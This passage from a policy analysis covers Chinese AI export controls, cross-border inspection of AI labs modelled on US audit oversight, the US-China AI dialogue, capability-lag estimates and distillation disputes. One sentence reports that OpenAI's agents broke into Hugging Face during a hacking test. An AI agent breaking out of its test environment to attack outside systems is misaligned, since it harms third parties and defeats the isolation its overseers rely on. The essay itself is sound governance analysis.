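The draft may affect outside auditors most by restricting material they would want to see, such as source code, checkpoints and training methods. A detailed technical file for the European AI Office could contain some of the same information. Moonshot might need an export licence to send such unpublished material from Beijing to Brussels, and the easier route for open-source releases would not obviously help. China's Data Security Law already forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement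 bodies without official approval. Moonshot could cite either rule to refuse a request. Safety test results are not on the list of core technology, so withholding them on export grounds would be harder to justify.

### What developers have done since

Within a week of the announcement, an account linked to China's state broadcaster posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas. The headline of The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this "approval", which overstates it if the companies only registered. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Reuters, as cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The state-media post is the only source for DeepSeek's registration,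 and Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the report names no model versions or destination countries.

Still, the registrations suggest that developers think the duty covers open releases. DeepSeek registered even though none of its released models had 2 trillion parameters. It may have been registering a larger model that it had not yet released, it may have thought that its models met the "global leading level" test because they were heavily used abroad, or it may have registered just as a precaution.

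Ding and Anderson report that several developers have weakened their models' ability to attack computer systems. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They also report that Alibaba withheld the weights when it released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model.

These changes followed the proposal, but that is weak evidence that it caused them. The evidence is weakest for Alibaba. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a summer 2026 newsletter post, notes that the company had already kept its best model closed by April, apparently for business reasons. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights, but it did so in August, two months before the announcement.

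The developers may also have known the rules were coming. By the summer, Reuters had reported that the Ministry of Commerce was talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access to advanced models. According to the state-media post, work on the revision began in the first half of the year. Moonshot could therefore have planned K3.1 Pro with the rules in mind before anyone outside the industry saw them. It may instead share the worry of Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who said in November that models would soon be good enough at hacking to do real harm.

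How much the reductions achieve depends on how the developers made them. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving material on cyberattacks out of training is a good but imperfect way to make open models harder to misuse. The experiments on filtering biological data support his view. If Moonshot only trained the model to refuse, the change would be much easier to undo. An outside laboratory could compare K3.1 Pro with K3 on ExploitBench, but it would need the weights to find out how easily someone could restore the lost ability.

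### Why Beijing wants the controls

The ministry says the proposed controls are meant to ensure safety. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use AI that generates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and said that oversight was meant to keep AI under human control. The cyber ban fits this explanation, as does a ban proposed in the same announcement on methods for making germs more dangerous. CrowdStrike gave a recent reason for concern in October, when it said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

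Safety explains the rules for large models much less well. The ministry automatically approves the release of a 5-trillion-parameter model's weights to the whole world, but reviews their transfer to a single foreign host, which could at least monitor its customers. It would have no reason to do this if it thought the weights themselves were dangerous. Safety is also not an obvious reason to control memory chip designs or software that translates China's minority languages.

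ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models, chips and clusters as mainly protection of intellectual property. This explains why developers can export API access freely, since a customer who sees only answers learns little about how the model works. It also explains why the draft lists training methods and source code, which stay private even after a developer publishes the weights. Automatic approval for open weights is harder to explain, because weights reveal a great deal. The ministry may have decided that the popularity of Chinese models abroad is worth the disclosure, as long as developers keep their training methods in China. ChinaTalk also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called intellectual property protection a matter of national security, so officials may not see a choice between protecting one and protecting the other.

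Some observers see the controls as leverage over countries that have come to depend on Chinese models. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so. The catalogue's history supports her argument, since in recent years the government has used it mostly for technologies in which other countries rely on China, such as processing rare earths and battery materials. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the machinery controls of the same month. China had already slowed customs clearance of tunnel-boring machines bound for India, apparently because it believed India was using them near the disputed border. The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a favour the government could withhold from other countries.

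The ministry denies targeting any country, and nothing so far shows that it has refused or delayed a model's release for political reasons. Beijing would also have less leverage over models than over minerals, because it could withhold only later versions.

Read entry by entry, the draft seems to be a safety rule for malicious code and an intellectual property rule for large models. But a licensing system gives the government leverage whether or not that was the purpose. If the ministry used that leverage, the first sign would probably be repeated, unexplained delays to an open release.

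### What developers publish about their own testing

None of these rules requires a Chinese developer to publish its safety tests, so SemiAnalysis's finding that few Chinese releases come with published safety results does not suggest that the companies broke Chinese law. Any company that registered a chatbot had to assess it, but the results went to the regulator.

The companies have published more when outsiders asked for it. DeepSeek's peer-reviewed article on R1 appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. Its safety assessment rates the model alone as moderately safe, about level with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rates it safer with DeepSeek's risk filter. A hospital that downloaded R1 got the model without the filter and would have had to add one itself. The assessment is useful, but people had already been building on R1 since January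 when it came out.

Voluntary promises have produced less. Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. At the end of 2025, METR, an American group that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

Lack of expertise is probably not the reason. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own framework for frontier risks, followed by a report on its tests of Chinese and American models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Z.ai's review of GLM-5.3 also shows that a developer can look for security problems before release and act on them. Z.ai warned organisations about their own flaws, but a bank deciding whether to use GLM-5.3 would want the review itself.

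The Cyberspace Administration could publish the assessments it already receives, without requiring new tests. A bank in Frankfurt would then know how often a model's Chinese service refused political questions, but it would still need other evidence about hacking risks.

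## Inspection across borders by agreement

Moonshot's training records are in Beijing, and neither the European Commission nor an American state can collect them without Chinese help. A foreign government could seek that help through an agreement, and the kinds of help it could request vary widely.

Under an inspection agreement, one country lets the other's inspectors in to read files and question staff. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's audits in place of its own. The US Food and Drug Administration relies on European inspections of medicine factories in this way, after checking that the European inspectorates met its standard. Under an agreement on shared methods, both countries use the same tests, but each runs them only on its own companies' models. Neither learns how the other's models performed unless they also exchange results.

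Mutual recognition requires both countries to have audits worth recognising, and neither has them yet for advanced AI. Illinois's annual audits start in 2028, and the assessments China's regulator receives come from the companies themselves and barely cover hacking. Mutual recognition may still look like the easiest of these options to agree on, because no foreign inspectors would enter companies' offices.

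### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

China has admitted American inspectors in one field, financial auditing, after obstructing them for almost two decades. Any company that sells shares on an American exchange needs an outside accounting firm to audit its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator that Congress created in 2002, inspects those firms. Its inspectors pick some audits and read the auditors' working papers, which record what they checked and found. The inspectors work in more than 50 jurisdictions.

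The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) traces China's resistance to American audit inspections. In 2009 China's securities regulator restricted access to audit documents on national security grounds. The two countries signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, which stalled when the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, judged that it was seeing too little. Meanwhile, about 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, were trading on American exchanges although American regulators had not properly inspected their auditors.

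In 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The PCAOB formally found in December 2021 that China was obstructing its inspections, so the first bans could have come in 2024.

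Beijing began to make concessions within months. Its earlier rules had said that Chinese authorities should carry out most on-site inspections and that foreign regulators should rely on the results, a one-way form of recognition. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022), a law firm note, reports that a draft of April 2022 dropped this demand. On 26 August the two sides signed a protocol. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff could see complete working papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved.

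The agreement's text is secret, reportedly at China's request, and the Chinese regulator described it differently. It said that the Americans would work from Hong Kong, and that Chinese officials would hand over the documents and take part in the interviews. It also said that inspectors could view some sensitive data, such as personal details, but not copy it. The Congressional Research Service warned that such terms might let China slow the inspections or steer them away from state-owned companies.

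The PCAOB therefore tested the agreement before accepting that China had complied. It sent more than 30 staff, over twice the usual number, to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers Hong Kong, and deliberately included large state-owned companies and sensitive industries, where China had refused access before. They added one audit after learning something new on the first day of fieldwork. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. This is the board's own account, and it had an interest in showing that the law had worked, but overlooking obstruction would also have been risky because some members of Congress were pressing for strict enforcement.

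In its first reports, published in 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four by PricewaterhouseCoopers, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work. Nobody outside China could have established this before. The inspectors chose audits partly for their risk, so seven out of eight is not the failure rate for Chinese auditing as a whole, and the board says that first inspections elsewhere have turned up similar problems. A poorly supported audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were false.

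The arrangement was still in place in October 2026, when the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai, although China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) adds that Washington is scrutinising the agreement more closely. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insists it has not lowered its standards in China and that cooperation depends on continued full access.

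The PCAOB inspects auditors, not the companies they audit, so it reviews work that someone else has already done. Applying this precedent to AI would require an independent firm that had audited Moonshot and kept files for a foreign inspector to check. But Chinese rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside an AI lab, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. An American inspector seeking access to Moonshot would be asking for more than any independent Chinese evaluator has a right to.

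### Whether AI has an equivalent of delisting

Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said in a statement released with the board's decision that only the leverage from the 2020 Act had made the access possible (PCAOB, 2022). The Congressional Research Service, which had less reason to praise the law, also thinks it probably prompted the deal. The timing supports this view, since China signed less than two years after the Act passed, following nearly twenty years of failed talks.

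The audit agreement is a fairly clear counterexample to the view of some Chinese analysts that threats don't work. In CBS News' *Chinese analysts say Trump should "understand pressure doesn't work"*, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Institute of Hong Kong says that pressure works on neither Xi nor China. But the threat behind the agreement was unusual. It was written into law, so China could not expect to talk an official out of it. It would end as soon as China complied, and it put at risk something China still had and wanted to keep.

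A listing requirement for AI could meet all of these conditions, but it would apply to few developers. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so Congress could make an AI inspection a condition of keeping them there. Alibaba could respond by relying on its Hong Kong listing. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek is privately held, so an American listing rule would not apply to them.

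Cloud contracts could give the US government some leverage over Moonshot. K3's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and the government could forbid American hosts to sign it unless Moonshot admitted inspectors. Moonshot would then have to weigh its income from those hosts against keeping its secrets. The rule would not affect GLM-5.2, which needs no such agreement.

Chips are the only one of these levers that affects every developer, because even a developer that earns nothing from its models needs computing power to train the next one. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States,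 according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington could offer a Chinese developer time in a Malaysian data centre in exchange for inspections, and end that access if the inspections stopped.

But Washington would give up what the controls are meant to achieve, because if Moonshot complied with a chip deal, it would get the computing power that American officials want to deny it. By contrast, the United States lost nothing when China complied with the audit law and its companies kept their listings. China can also retaliate more effectively than it did in 2022. Trump backed down from 100% tariffs in late 2025 after Beijing threatened to limit supplies of rare earth materials, according to CBS News.

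The remaining way to press developers to accept inspection is to threaten their access to customers, which, as in Europe, works better against developers that sell a service. Suppose two developers would each give up $50 million a year to keep inspectors out. One earns $200 million a year from American customers of its API, and the other posts its weights under the MIT licence and earns $5 million a year from a small API. If the United States threatened to close its market, the first would probably let the inspectors in and the second would not. The second would also keep its American users and the reputation they bring, because American hosts could go on serving its model. To prevent that, Washington would have to ban the hosts from running the weights, and most of the cost would fall on American companies.

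The Chinese government, not the listed companies, had been obstructing the PCAOB, and it relented when well over a trillion dollars of shares were at risk. Sales of Chinese AI models in the United States are tiny by comparison, so Beijing has much less reason to allow inspections of them.

### Joint testing and the institutions China has built

International arrangements for AI so far are much closer to shared methods than to inspection. In November 2024 the United States, the UK, Singapore and other governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests to check whether institutes in different countries get the same results from the same model. Its first exercise used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, and its second, on how models behave in different languages, used models from Google and France's Mistral. China was not among the founding members, and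 no Chinese institute took part when CAISI and UK AISI tested K3 together in July 2026.

China launched its counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing research bodies whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. As of June 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself. If UK AISI proposed a joint test of the next Kimi model, CnAISDA could discuss it but would have to find a member to do the work. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has already tested Chinese and American models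 for dangerous abilities, would be an obvious choice.

Singer and colleagues think that some of CnAISDA's experts worry about catastrophic risks, but the government backs it mainly to have a voice in international discussions. That would explain why it has well-connected people and no testing role. This also limits what a foreign institute can get from CnAISDA, which has no obvious way to make Moonshot hand anything over.

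The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is newer and larger. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Homeland Security News Wire describes its purpose as spreading Chinese AI abroad. That is different from inspecting it, but WAICO's members could still help an overseer. Governments that build public services on Chinese models need to know how those models behave, and Beijing may be more willing to grant a request for test results from a WAICO member than one from Washington. It is unclear whether a member would risk its easier access to Chinese technology by asking awkward questions.

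### The US–China dialogue

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it "in November 2026". Expectations were modest, since Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

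Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be an agreement on shared methods, the least intrusive of the cross-border arrangements.

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement,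 which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it does not affect what a bank or a safety institute can find out about Kimi, and neither side has a way to check that the other complies. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published a shared test by late November. The exchange that Bessent expected may have taken place in private, or it may not have taken place.

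The incident channel was also unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He adds that they would need technical staff and a way to protect sensitive information. He suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.

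Washington only partly meets the first requirement, because the duty to report incidents comes from state laws rather than a federal statute. Open weights make reporting harder. If an agent built on K3 broke into a hospital's network from a rented server in Brazil, Moonshot might never hear about it, and then a duty on developers would not produce a report. The hospital or the host would have to report the break-in, and both might be in countries outside the channel.

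### What each side would refuse to show

American visitors already have trouble getting meetings with Chinese technology companies. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou but could not meet with some of the leading ones. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a commentary on the state-run site China Economic Net, notes that the commission had called for tighter export controls and more sanctions the year before. Companies have little reason to meet with visitors they expect to recommend sanctions.

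Neither government has published a list of what it would withhold from an inspector, but existing rules and disputes make much of it predictable.

| What an inspector would want | Why Beijing would probably refuse | Why Washington would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights, code and training methods | China's proposed export rules restrict them | They help to keep American developers ahead |
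| Training data | It may include data that Chinese law protects, or evidence of distillation | It may include customers' data or material at issue in copyright suits |
| Records of the chips used | They could expose smugglers and lead to sanctions | They would show where American computing power is and how much there is |
| Detailed results of hacking tests | They could reveal flaws that Chinese agencies want to fix or use | They could reveal flaws that American agencies want to fix or use |

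Financial inspectors caused less difficulty because reading how an accountant checked a company's sales doesn't let anyone copy the company. But an engineer who learns a training method during an inspection can use it after returning home. Letting inspectors look at material without copying it protects a customer list fairly well, but it doesn't stop an engineer from remembering a training method.

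Beijing would also want the same rights in return. In 2022 it spoke of "mutual" and "reciprocal" oversight, which was a small concession for Washington because few American companies sell shares in mainland China. In AI, reciprocity would mean letting Chinese inspectors into Anthropic or OpenAI, and probably no American government would agree to that.

### Narrower deals

An incident report can leave out most of what the table lists. It has to include what the system did, which targets it reached and how to stop it, but not how the developer trained it. The main obstacles to reporting are embarrassment and the fear that the other side will use the report as evidence. The countries could reduce that fear by starting with accidents, which Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes from deliberate attacks, according to VOA. A government is more likely to report an accident than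 an operation it may have ordered.

Common tests before release would also reveal little, because Moonshot could run them on its own premises and publish the scores without showing any foreigner its code. Open weights largely answer the usual objection that nobody could tell whether Moonshot had reported its scores honestly, since outsiders can repeat the tests once the model is out. Moonshot would publish the hash of the model's files along with the scores. After the release, CAISI or UK AISI would check that the files matched the hash, run the same tests, and find any false score within weeks. Each country's institute would also have to keep some similar questions private, as CAISI does, and compare the results.

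Such a deal would be lopsided if it covered closed models, because Americans could check K3's successor after its release, while a Chinese institute would have to rely on the scores Anthropic reported for Claude. The two governments could start with only open-weight models, testing the next Kimi or GLM and the next Muse Glimmer or Nemotron. Shanghai AI Laboratory could download the American models as easily as CAISI downloads the Chinese ones. A developer in either country could still keep a stronger model in-house, and the agreement would give the other country no right to ask about it.

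## Whether rising foreign capability weakens the case for domestic audits

Until the United States and China agree on common tests, American governments can demand records only from American developers. Some people oppose even that, arguing that audits would slow Anthropic and OpenAI while Moonshot and DeepSeek catch up. Whether they are right depends partly on how far behind the Chinese developers are, and estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from two months to a year.

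### How far behind the Chinese and open-weight models are

Most estimates of this capability lag count the months between the release of an open-weight or Chinese model and the release of the earliest leading model that did as well on the same tests. CAISI found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, a lag of eight months. In July, it found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 on overall ability, a lag of six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months.

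UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. It puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks that each test a particular skill. In a simulated attack on a whole network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

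Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Its newest estimate, from 16 October 2026, covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

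| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five subjects | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, overall | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models, overall | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
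| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of how far foreign models lag differ in large part because they use different tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek published, but only models about eight months old on CAISI's wider set, which includes unpublished tests.

Benchmark scores can make the gap between Chinese and US models look smaller than it is. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the public benchmark LiveBench and Anthropic's model 83.4. Models that differ a lot in ability can get similar scores once a benchmark has become easy for all of them. On Artificial Analysis's index in late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 65, a gap of 28%, although part of that gap came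 from new tests on which Chinese models do worse.

A lag in months also looks backward. It gives the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, not the time it will take to match today's best. *How far behind are open models?* separates these two measures, and Epoch AI's figures show why that matters. In May the average open-weight lag was four months, or eight points on the index. But OpenAI needed eight and a half months to gain about eight points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the Epoch AI trend of 14 points a year for the leading models, eight points would take about seven months:

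8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9.

*How far behind are open models?* also warns of an opposite bias, which could make open models' lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score has often been a bit lucky, and if testers run more closed models than open ones, the lucky model will usually be closed.

The date of the comparison matters too, because the lag is shortest when a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows until the next one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth in September. It fell because several American companies had released better models.

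Chinese models are clearly improving, but it is much less clear that they are catching up with American ones. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by between four and 14. UK AISI saw the lag in hacking narrow during 2026, but Epoch AI's October figure is at the top of UK AISI's range. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the overall lag could reach nine months now that Chinese companies have more trouble renting advanced chips and distilling American models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range of three to 12 months.

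### The case against auditing American developers

The argument that foreign competition makes domestic audits pointless has four steps:

1. Audits cost American developers money or delay their releases.
2. Customers respond by switching to foreign models that nobody has audited.
3. Those models are good enough to replace the American ones.
4. The risk therefore moves abroad, and the audits achieve nothing.

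The Trump administration has come closest to making this argument. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump said that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to beat the country's adversaries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a related but narrower view. In an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if democracies slow AI development by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. But he means slowing AI development in general, and he supports mandatory safety testing.

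No developer has gone through an audit under an American AI law, so there is no direct evidence of what one costs. Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates go up to several million dollars a year. Illinois will require audits only of companies with revenue above $500 million, for which a $5 million audit would be less than 1% of revenue. For a company with Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, it would be almost 5%, which is a good reason to exempt smaller companies. The time a developer's engineers spend on an audit may cost more than the auditor's fee, but nobody has published an estimate of it.

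Delaying a release would probably hurt a leading developer more than the cost of an audit. Even a basic audit can take a few months, but Illinois will require an annual audit that no release has to wait for. Rising foreign capability would be a much stronger argument against a future law that could require an audit before each release.

Even without an audit law, American companies have already moved a lot of work to Chinese models, mainly because those models are cheap. UK AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both always solved. In one pair, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. If an audit raised the price of Opus 4.6 by 1%, a task would cost about 15 cents more, which is unlikely to drive away a customer who has stayed with Anthropic despite a nine-dollar difference.

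Customers also don't always switch when a better foreign model appears. Kimi K2 Thinking was more capable than earlier open-weight models, yet CAISI found that its first-month downloads were only a tenth of DeepSeek R1's and less than a twentieth of those for OpenAI's gpt-oss over the same period after release. Download counts are an imperfect measure of adoption, but differences this large are probably meaningful.

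The risk of losing access to a model gives companies a much stronger reason to switch than an audit with a known date and published criteria would. In June 2026, the US export order cut foreign customers off from Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and Mondaq advises companies to consider that risk when choosing a model.

Chinese models are already good enough for many jobs. Axios reports that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 for text answers while costing 40% less, and that it beat even Fable 5 at building web pages. K3 was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, one of the dangerous abilities that audits are meant to examine, but that gap doesn't matter to a company that wants a web page. The argument that foreign capability weakens the case for domestic audits is therefore most convincing for ordinary business use and least convincing for catastrophic risk, which the American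 state laws address.

Audits would still achieve something even if the first three steps are right and many customers leave. A hospital that replaces an audited American model with an unaudited Chinese one does lose some protection. But the American developer would still have its most advanced models, and it could cause harm with them before it had any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. No customer's choice between GPT and Kimi would have prevented that, but an auditor who examined how OpenAI isolates its tests might have.

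### How much of the lead an audit could use up

Whether an audit delay shortens an American developer's lead depends on how its foreign rivals catch up. Suppose the developer could release a finished model today and, without an audit, a Chinese rival would match it L months from now. An audit then delays the release by d months. If the rival makes progress independently, it still catches up L months from now, so the American developer has the market to itself for only L − d months. If the rival can catch up only by distilling the American model, it has to wait for the release, so it catches up d + L months from now and the lead is still L months.

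| Lag (L) | How the rival makes progress | Lead with d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Independently | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 months | By distilling released models | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 months | Independently | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 months | By distilling released models | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A lead of −2 means the Chinese model reaches customers two months before the American one. If half of the rival's progress depends on distillation, a delay of d months reduces an initial lead of L months to L − d/2. For example, a three-month delay reduces a four-month lead to two and a half months.

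These figures apply only to audits that hold up a release. If the auditors work alongside the developer during training, d is close to zero and the lead stays at four or seven months whatever the rival does. The auditors may still find a serious fault that delays the release, but finding such faults is the purpose of the audit. The six-month column accounts for most of the lost lead in the table, and there seems to be little reason to run an audit that long if it starts only when the model is finished.

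The lead in the table is also a lead in the market. The American developer can keep building its next model during an audit, so a three-month audit of every model shortens its market lead by three months in total, however many models are audited. If each audit stopped all development for three months, an independent rival would gain three months per generation and erase a seven-month lead by the third. Opponents of audits sometimes seem to have such a development pause in mind, but none of the state laws requires one.

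A developer might also feel that a one-month lead is too small. Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel comfortable slowing down. None had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing to China has become partly independent of the measured gap, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent objection to regulation. If no lead would ever be enough, better estimates of L won't change anyone's mind.

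### How much Chinese developers owe to distillation

According to Business Standard, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee in a letter of 10 June that about 25,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba had exchanged 28.8 million messages with Claude in six weeks. Alibaba denies this. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale to build K3. According to The Decoder, the model he meant was Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot had not answered him by August. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from advanced American models, The Korea Times reports.

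Anthropic's numbers are plausible. They come to about 27 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could reach, so such accounts would be hard to spot one at a time. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, Alibaba would have collected about 58 billion tokens. That is less than half a percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train Kimi K2, and too little to pretrain a large model. But it is plenty for post-training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one post-training stage of R1. If the accusation is true, distillation could explain a good part of how a Qwen model behaves as an assistant, but Alibaba would still have had to build the underlying model itself.

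The timing weakens the charge that Moonshot distilled Fable. Because of the June export order, foreign customers had less than three weeks of ordinary access to Fable 5 before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used accounts that appeared to be American, or learned from older Claude models, and post-training can be quick. But it is hard to believe that most of K3's ability came from Fable.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in this dispute. They compete with Chinese models that cost much less, and both have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open releases tied to unauthorised distillation. Their records of who used their models are the best evidence available, but outsiders can't inspect them. The three security agencies don't sell models, though they may have relied on what the companies told them.

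The companies on the other side have interests too. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and others published an open letter calling distillation a normal engineering method and asking for narrow legal measures against unlawful extraction. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model, and Meta makes such models. OpenAI backed the letter's position, which is in tension with its reported request for restrictions. The market research firm IDC, which defends open models, objects to treating good performance as a sign of theft, because closed developers could then claim to own technical progress in general. This is a fair objection to inferring distillation from K3's scores, but it doesn't address an accusation based on account records.

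Independent evidence of distillation is thin. K3's weakness at hacking fits the charge that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, but doesn't prove it. Recent efforts to prevent distillation may provide a better test. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning, which Tom's Hardware says is causing DeepSeek trouble. If Chinese developers depended heavily on distillation, they should start to fall further behind. But the United States also tightened its chip rules in November, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the limits on distillation or on chips caused it.

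Distillation probably helps Chinese developers to some extent, so the effect of an audit delay is somewhere between the rows of the table. The claim that China keeps up mainly by copying is hard to reconcile with the claim that audits would give it the lead. If China does rely mainly on copying, a later American release also means a later Chinese one, and the delay would reduce the American lead very little.

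### The lag as warning time

UK AISI draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same lag. It calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can get ready for similar models that anyone can download. On this view, a bank can learn from tests of Claude or GPT what an attacker will be able to run on rented hardware four to seven months later, and it needs those results sooner as foreign models catch up.

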